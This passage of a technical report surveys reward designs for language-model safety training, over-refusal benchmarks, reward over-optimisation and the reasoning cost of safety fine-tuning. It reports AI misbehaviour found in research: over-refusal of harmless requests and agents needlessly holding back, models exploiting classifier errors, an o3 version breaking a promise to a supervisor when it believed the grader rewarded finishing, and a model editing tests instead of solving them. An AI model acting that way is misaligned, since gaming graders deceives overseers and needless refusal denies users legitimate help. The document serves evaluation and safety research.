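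Both scores could rise because Alpaca was far from the point where improving one would lower the other, and because the training also rewarded helpfulness. The evaluation prompts came mostly from work on safety, and the team did not report ordinary tests of mathematics or knowledge. The results therefore support the method as a way of balancing two rewards, but they do not show how much, if at all, it weakens other skills.

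### A switch between two reward models

For the chat version of its Llama 2 model, Meta kept the helpfulness and safety scores apart and used one of them at a time. The formula in *Llama 2* (2023) is

$$r=\begin{cases}s&\text{if the prompt is flagged or }s<0.15\\h&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts likely to draw out unsafe replies. Before the update, it also rescaled the scores, without changing their order, to balance them against the KL penalty.

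If the car-theft prompt is tagged, only safety counts, so the refusal scores 1.0 and beats the partial answer, which scores 0.95. Without the tag, the partial answer loses to the full answer. The full answer's safety score of 0.3 is above the cutoff, so its reward is its helpfulness score of 1.0. Tagged and untagged prompts can differ very little, since a user can ask for the same information in innocent or suspicious words.

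The cutoff also creates a jump in the reward. On an untagged prompt, a very helpful reply with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while an equally helpful reply with a score of 0.16 earns 1.0. Raising the safety score further adds nothing to the reward. Meta chose 0.15 because 89% of the replies that fell below it on a test set were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. On untagged prompts, the unsafe replies it missed would have earned their ordinary helpfulness scores.

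The design assumes that the tags are right and that helpfulness doesn't matter on a tagged prompt. Meta softened the second assumption. In its guidelines, it asked the people writing example answers to address safety concerns, explain the risks and then give further information where possible, and the model learned to write detailed safe replies. Unlike the score in the example, a safety score trained on human comparisons of such replies may well have favored them over a bare refusal.

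Meta trained two reward models because a single model had trouble learning both helpfulness and safety. Each model did better on its own goal, though the difference was small for safety. The safety model predicted human safety choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness choices, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%.

To test whether safety training made the model less helpful, Meta trained six versions with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples. The average safety score rose as the safety data increased, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. False refusals reached only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous,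 such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". These results are encouraging about adding safety data to a large supply of helpfulness data. They are weaker evidence about the switch in the reward formula, because Meta varied only the data and used its own reward models to produce the scores.

### Rewards built from written rules

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the safety score into small questions. Does the reply apologize? Does it criticize the user? Does it contain forbidden content? A helpful-only language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each statement about the reply is true. The total reward adds these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness score:

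$$r=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *φᵢ* is the probability for statement *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The grader can also combine several statements into a class, such as an ideal reply.

A written policy defines a good reply as a short, polite refusal when the user asks for criminal advice, a gentler and more personal reply when the user is considering self-harm, and full help when the request is harmless but the subject is sensitive. The team used a model to write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the replies correctly. People had to label only 518 replies, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

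The team also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal reply, −⅓ for a harmless reply that is still unacceptable, and −1 for forbidden content. Suppose the policy calls for a refusal to the car-theft question, and the partial answer counts as unacceptable. Adding these weights to the helpfulness scores gives 1.1 for the refusal, 0.27 for the partial answer and 0 for the full answer. If the policy calls for full help, the full answer is the ideal reply and scores 2.0. As with Llama 2, the result depends heavily on how the developer has classified the prompt. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones.

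Mu and colleagues compared a helpful-only model, a model trained on human-labeled safety data, and a model trained with rule-based rewards. Team members judged the replies without knowing which model produced them.

| Model | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-labeled safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

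F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either is low. The rule-based model's lead of 5.4 points over the human-labeled one is well outside the margin of error, but its lead of 1.3 points over the helpful-only model is not. The helpful-only model had no safety training, so its second place on a test of safe behavior is strange. F1 gives equal weight to refusing a harmless request and giving dangerous help, though many developers would consider dangerous help worse. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the helpful-only model avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time, against 96% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the human-labeled one.

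The first version of the human-labeled model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This happened even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The team added more bad refusals by hand and trained the model again, and the table shows the corrected version. A rule that directly penalizes refusing a harmless request avoids this failure.

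Mu and colleagues also compared a helpful-only model with its safe counterparts on ordinary tests, which Anthropic did not do for Mythos 5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the helpful-only model scored 75.9% and the rule-based model scored 74.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 38.5% and 38.8%. The team concluded that its method did not affect capability. The standard errors on MMLU were nearly one percentage point for each model, so the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost four points. Comparing the models question by question might have narrowed that range.

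Rule-based rewards assume that the developer can state good behavior in simple, checkable terms. Mu and colleagues accept that this would be harder for something like the quality of an essay. Deciding which rules apply also takes work. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 rules and trained a program to pick five for each pair of replies, favoring relevant rules on which the two replies differed most. The reward model they trained on the resulting labels ranked first for safety on a public leaderboard in January 2025. Their rules reach the language model only through that reward model. Mu and colleagues had deliberately skipped this step because information can get lost in it.

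### Teaching the model the policy

A model trained on any of these rewards has to infer the safety policy from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the policy's text directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, and trains it to be helpful without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of the policy to each safety prompt and has a model reason about the policy and reply. After filtering out poor replies, it removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the reasoning model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and replies. The model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. OpenAI then trains it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

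OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. But o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

In this method, the reward still depended on whether the model had correctly refused or complied. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of a failure. OpenAI's o3 model, also trained with deliberative alignment, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The details would have been equally useful to an attacker in both cases, but o3 supplied calculations and a list of parts when the wording was more neutral and refused when it sounded more suspicious.

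### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's answer, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, was to judge what the reply contains instead of what the user seems to want. The new reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

A reply that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has a score of 0, and minor violations fall in between. A severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply gets very little. In the car-theft example, the partial answer gets the highest reward at 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the full answer and 0.10 for the refusal.

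The helpfulness score counts indirect help as well as direct help, so a refusal can score well if it gives a reason and suggests something the user can safely do. If the refusal in the example did this well enough to raise its *h* to 0.6, its reward would be 0.60, higher than the partial answer's.

OpenAI changed the earlier fine-tuning stage to match. Its examples teach the model to choose among answering directly, giving high-level guidance without operational detail, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier rather than on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but it should still refuse someone who states an intention to do harm.

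Multiplying the scores removes the need to choose a weight, but it still fixes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a 10% cut in either score reduces the reward equally. Suppose the classifier had given the full answer a safety score of 0.6. The product would then be 0.60, and the full answer would score higher than the partial one. Under the subtractive penalty with *L* at 2, the full answer would score only 0.2, and the partial answer would still score higher. A developer who finds the product too lenient could square the safety score, which lowers the full answer to 0.36 and the partial answer to 0.54, but that amounts to choosing a weight again.

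The formula also relies on *s* measuring how serious a violation is, but many classifiers estimate how likely it is that a violation has occurred. With such a classifier, a reply that is probably harmless but might be catastrophic could score well. When *h* is zero, the reward is zero whatever the safety score, so training does not favor a useless safe reply over a useless harmful one. Like every other design, this one carries the classifier's mistakes into the reward, and a model can learn to exploit them.

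### The safe-completions experiments

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pretraining data and general post-training, in a setup similar to that of OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3, which received refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which received safe-completion training. These two models also differ in many other ways.

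The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model wrote four replies to every prompt. Automated graders marked each reply as safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer).

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious prompts. The only setback was a small drop in safety on malicious prompts about illegal activity. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt.

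OpenAI also hired people to check these results on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

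The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

The remaining failures were milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the controlled safe-completion model than to its counterpart, and half as often to GPT-5 Thinking as to o3. Automated grading showed a similar shift, including on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe replies to those prompts, 42.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was equally safe on the biology prompts and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The milder failures fit the design of the reward, which penalizes serious violations more than slight ones, whereas a right-or-wrong score penalizes both equally.

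The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts calls for more caution. A curt refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale, while one that offers useful alternatives can score up to 3, and the new reward encourages the model to offer them. Part of the gain therefore comes from a better style of refusing, which is useful but doesn't recover a lost ability. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe replies, so each model's average covers a somewhat different set of replies.

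The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the product formula, because the controlled models differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as in their reward, and OpenAI did not report a version with the same examples and a subtractive penalty. The comparison shows that refusal training had made models less useful on sensitive prompts than safety required, and that a developer can recover some of that usefulness without making the model less safe. It does not measure the total performance gap from an unrestricted model, because it included no helpful-only model and no ordinary tests of skill.

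### The designs in recent use

OpenAI confirms in the GPT-5 system card that it used safe-completions in the released models, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* specifies that these included both the reasoning and chat versions. That training is still based on deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines deliberative alignment and traces some unsafe behavior to the base model.

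Academic work has stayed closer to limiting average harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied Dai and colleagues' adjustable weight to models that handle both images and text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposed enforcing the limit with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors, including RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. This addresses a weakness of limiting only the average, which can stay low even if the model occasionally gives a full answer.

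The 2026 paper's method, LARA, keeps the separate helpfulness and harm scores but does not retrain the model. It applies the trade-off between them while the trained model generates text. Like a filter, it leaves the model's skills intact, although it can still steer the model away from a useful answer.

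## What classifier errors teach the model

A model trained against a safety classifier learns to refuse harmless questions if the classifier flags harmless answers, and to write more harmful answers if the classifier passes them.

### When refusing pays better than answering

Suppose a user asks which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.1. Both are safe, but with probability *p* the classifier mistakes the full answer for a harmful one and gives it a safety score of 0. Under a fixed penalty of weight *L*, the full answer earns 1 − *pL* on average, so refusing pays better once

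$$p>\frac{0.9}{L}$$

At a weight of 2, the model earns more reward by refusing once the false alarm rate passes 45%, and at a weight of 20 that threshold drops to 4.5%. If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a false alarm reduces the answer's reward to zero, not below it, so refusing earns more only once the rate passes 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous requests. If the classifier misses a harmful full answer with probability *q*, the answer's expected reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)*L* under the penalty and *q* under the product.

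| Reward | Refusing a harmless request pays better when false alarms exceed | Answering a dangerous request pays better when misses exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, *L* = 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Penalty, *L* = 20 | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness × safety | 90% | 10% |

A heavy penalty keeps the model refusing dangerous requests even if the classifier misses most harmful answers, but a few false alarms are enough to cause over-refusal. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores causes over-refusal only when false alarms are frequent, but harmful answers score higher than refusals once the classifier misses more than a tenth of them. These thresholds change if refusals get credit for offering useful alternatives, as they do at OpenAI. If a good refusal scores 0.6, over-refusal begins when the false alarm rate exceeds 40%, and harmful answers score higher than refusals when the miss rate exceeds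 60%.

The false alarm rate matters separately for each kind of request. A classifier that flags 1% of all harmless answers might flag half of those about poisons, and the model would learn to refuse questions about poisons while answering other questions normally. The KL penalty makes the change more gradual. At a weight of 20 and a false alarm rate of 6%, the full answer earns −0.2 on average. If the starting model refuses 2% of such questions, fully optimised training raises that to 29% with *β* at 0.1 and to 89% with *β* at 0.05.

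### How researchers test for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test, is a set of short questions written by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with small changes in wording, which help identify models that answer everything. The researchers read each reply and marked it as an answer, a refusal or a partial refusal, such as declining to help "kill time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

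*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing to get a much larger set. The team used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that still sound risky. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, from which the team took a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts serves the same purpose as XSTest's unsafe ones.

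Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues found that 16% of toxic prompts passed the vote, and they estimated that if 10% of prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because models refuse toxic prompts more often. If they refuse 90% of the toxic prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, about 8% of the refused prompts are toxic, and a model with perfect judgement would appear to over-refuse by that amount.

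XSTest has the opposite problem of being too easy. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that none of XSTest's safe prompts triggered over-refusal in three of the five models tested. It also found that both test sets often conflict with human judgments of what counts as over-refusal.

Researchers also need a way to recognise a refusal. Cui and colleagues searched for stock phrases in the replies to the full set and used GPT-4 for the hard subset. The two methods differed by only 1 to 2 percentage points on the samples they compared. A safety classifier is unsuitable because it would label a polite refusal of a harmless question as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) shows that the classifier Llama Guard 3 usually gives lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching for fine-tuned models. The reference labels can also be wrong. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a refusal detector appeared to raise four false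 alarms on one benchmark's harmless prompts, but three of the replies were explicit refusals mislabelled "no refusal" in the benchmark.

### Over-refusal in recent models

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan ran several of these tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two judge models had to agree before a reply counted as a refusal. The six models refused 15.2 to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that look unsafe, but only 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, so XSTest alone would make over-refusal look nearly solved.

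Jordan also counted the model's own refusals separately from the prompts that external classifiers blocked. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the classifiers blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused 6.2%. Retraining the model could therefore recover at most about a quarter of the missing answers.

Refusal rates depend at least as much on the subject as on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives models biology prompts that range from benign to borderline and beyond. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at the benign prompts, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Wording also had a large effect. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the whole set in its standard form and 86.7% under one alternative framing. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which asks models to reason about and modify real laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models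 refused none of 1,490 requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% and scored zero on each refused request.

Agents can over-refuse by stopping when they should act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) presents workplace cases in which an agent must either proceed or hold back. Across all models and settings tested, agents wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. More reasoning did not always help. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly held back in 9 of 56 cases with minimal reasoning and in 19 of 56 with high reasoning. The benchmark contains many cases designed to provoke needless caution, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

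Cui and colleagues found that the models that refused the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Both numbers partly measure how readily a model refuses anything, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) counted harmful replies instead, so a safe answer to a toxic prompt didn't count against a model. Across 21 open-weight models, they found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful replies (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did worse on both measures, at 40.7% and 11.7%. The harm figures are less certain than the refusal figures because the study's two judge models agreed much less about harm.

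### Optimising a reward too far

A model can also raise its reward by finding replies that the scorer rates too highly. This is called over-optimisation when further gains in the score make the replies worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in an artificial setting, where a "gold standard" reward model stood in for human judges and defined the "true" quality of a reply. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models against these imperfect copies, and checked the results with the original.

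For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of change that the KL penalty uses. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the size of the imperfect reward model and its training data (this *β* is not the strength of the KL penalty). Quality rises at first, peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>, and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value of *d*. A developer who watches only the training reward can train past the peak without noticing.

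A KL penalty can stop training before the peak, but it also limits the gain in safety. A more accurate reward model is a better solution, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Training directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

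### Checking a safety judge before using it as a reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) examined how over-optimisation works with safety judges. Jev is a commercial model that gives a probability as its answer to a fixed question, such as whether a reply is harmful. To save money, developers can accept such a judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. A harmful reply that the judge confidently passes never gets a second check, so a model in training could learn to write more replies of that kind.

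The team first fixed the wording of the question and a confidence threshold for the judge, Jev. They chose 93%, the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts were right on 100 labelled replies. They then tested Jev on a larger set of human-labelled replies. Next, they trained language models against Jev, used two other judges to track the harm it passed, and had people check replies from late in training. When the supplier releases a new version of Jev, the developer repeats the offline tests and monitors new training runs. Rescoring all 4,324 offline replies cost 14 cents.

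Before training, the classifier Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each missed about half of those 30. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed only about three. A second classifier therefore adds less protection than its own error rate suggests.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The basic reward was one minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, and one minus the probability of refusal on borderline and ordinary prompts. Variants of this reward rounded the harm score to yes or no, sent uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o mini, added a helpfulness score on the borderline and ordinary prompts, or replaced Jev with WildGuard. The table gives the Llama results from two training runs per reward. HarmBench measures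 harmful compliance, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on ordinary instructions.

| Reward | Successful attacks on HarmBench | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev, rounded to yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
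| Jev, with uncertain cases sent to GPT-4o mini | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

When the reward used only Jev's probability, the model became safer and refused fewer borderline prompts, but its ordinary answers got worse. The reward required only that an answer not be a refusal, so a poor answer could score as high as a good one. Adding the helpfulness score reversed this decline on Llama and reduced it on Qwen.

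Harmful replies that Jev confidently rated safe became less common in all 11 runs that used its probability, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. In one Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. In most runs, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful replies, because training removed harmful replies more quickly when Jev detected them.

Rounding the same scores to yes or no had the opposite effect. The harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one Llama run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other, even though HarmBench showed fewer successful attacks. One possible reason is that training compares eight replies to the same prompt, so the model can learn nothing from a prompt when all eight get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with yes-or-no scores and for 70 to 75% with probabilities.

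With WildGuard as the reward, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, according to one of the two monitoring judges. Most of the replies behind this increase opened with a refusal and then complied with the request. The other judge missed nearly all of them, which is a good reason to use more than one judge.

Using two automated judges still doesn't establish how much harm remains. Two annotators checked 60 late replies that Jev had confidently passed but one of the monitoring judges had flagged. The final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful, although the annotators often disagreed. The audit found ten confidently passed replies that were harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each.

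GPT-4o mini's errors also show how false alarms can teach a model to over-refuse. In the audit, it flagged 58.1% of the harmless replies that Jev was uncertain about. Llama's refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose in both runs that used GPT-4o mini. The results for Qwen are less clear. The starting model refused 17.9% of those prompts. The two runs with GPT-4o mini ended at 74.3% and 17.7%, and the two with Jev's probability alone ended at 47.8% and 76.9%. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem, and two runs per reward are too few to say which reward handles it best. Most of the changes in Llama would not have shown up on XSTest, where its refusal rate stayed between 2.8% and 9.6%.

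### Feedback in place of a refusal

A false alarm does less damage if it leads to a second attempt rather than a refusal. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's WaltzRL, which trains a second model to advise the first. Both start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first model drafts a reply, and the second labels it as unsafe, as an over-refusal or as acceptable. If there is a problem, the second model explains how to fix it, and the first revises the reply once.

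The replying model earns 1 if its reply is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The advising model earns the difference that its advice made:

$$\text{improvement}=R(\text{revised reply})-R(\text{first draft})$$

The adviser gets this reward only when its labels match those of a separate judge model. Without that condition, the labels became less accurate during training. The team first trained the adviser alone, then both models together. The training prompts were attacks from WildJailbreak and borderline requests from OR-Bench.

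| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Starting model with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on one model, same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same trained model with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Correct labels turned into stock advice | 7.0% | 16.6% |
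| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

These figures are averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts. Training one model with the same reward reduced over-refusal almost as much as WaltzRL did. Adding the second model mainly improved safety, lowering the attack success rate from 12.2% to 3.7%. When the researchers gave the model stock advice with a correct label, it often still refused harmless requests unless the advice also explained why an answer would be safe.

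The reduction in over-refusal may not carry over to other prompts. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 45.3% to 9.9%, but the training prompts came from the same collection. On the harmless prompts from FORTRESS, a separate benchmark, refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

Scores on general skills changed little, although the training included no general helpfulness prompts. MMLU went from 68.0% to 68.1% and GPQA from 34.8% to 33.8%. However, a second model adds computation and delay. After training, the adviser intervened on 6.7% of ordinary instructions, down from 42.6%, and on 43.1% of OR-Bench's borderline prompts.

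### Models that follow their grader

A more capable model might reason about what its grader rewards and act accordingly, even when it knows that its developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

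A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain tool, but made them promise a supervisor not to use it.

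| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, gave a similar result. In 14 coding tests, the researchers set the grader's supposed preference on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, against that of users, company leaders or EU law. The model sided with the grader more often as training went on, but its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

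Training on a reward the model could cheat had an even larger effect. Redwood Research, another safety research group, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On short programming tasks, the grader's supposed preference shifted this model's style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training on Kimi K2.5 raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

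These experiments provide evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. But they cover one o3 run and mostly short coding tasks, and none of the rewards came from a safety classifier. So they don't show that safety rewards cause reward-seeking, or that the released o3 refuses dangerous requests only because it expects a grader to check. They do raise the possibility that a model already seeking reward when safety training begins will learn what the classifier accepts rather than what the policy requires. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a safety-trained model opposite beliefs about which requests the classifier flags, then comparing what they refuse.

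## How safety training weakens reasoning

Developers often build a safe reasoning model by first training it to reason at length, then fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This fine-tuning can greatly reduce the model's accuracy in mathematics and science, even though the examples contain neither.

### The Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers built it by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, on worked examples of long reasoning. The fine-tuning made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

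The team then fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B separately on two datasets of 1,000 safety examples each, making five passes through the data. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every harmful question is followed by the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other dataset, a sample from *SafeChain* (2025), has several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal.

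They tested each version on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure harmfulness, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful replies.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
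| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful replies but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model ended up worse at these tests than the assistant it was built from. SafeChain halved the harmful replies and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. Its drop on AIME was three problems, which could easily be chance. Its drop on MATH500 was 21 problems, which would be just outside the 95% margin for chance even if the two versions had never failed the same problem. However, this margin doesn't cover variation between training runs.

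Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using only GPQA to test reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points and left the model about as harmful as before. It lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only one point, but that model's share of harmful replies fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that the DeepSeek model's score fell so little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled its own writing.

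Researchers disagree about how much training on the SafeChain dataset weakens reasoning. *SafeChain* reports that this training preserved mathematics and coding scores in DeepSeek's 7B and 8B reasoning models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, found almost no change in the 7B model (69.2% to 69.3%) and a loss of 3.6 points in the 8B. But *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a drop of roughly 20% across four small reasoning models, including the same two, even with ordinary reasoning examples mixed into the training data. The dataset alone can't explain such different results on the same model, so the training settings or test conditions must matter too.

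### Overwritten weights

A neural network uses overlapping sets of weights for different skills. Fine-tuning on refusals changes whichever weights make refusals more likely, and the model may need some of those weights for algebra. If this causes the decline in reasoning, restricting how the weights can change should reduce it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, examined how full fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal dataset changed a 14-billion-parameter model. In most layers, the change had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, meaning it was spread over many independent directions. Earlier research found that one or a few directions inside a model largely control whether it refuses, so much of this change may have been unnecessary.

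They compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it:

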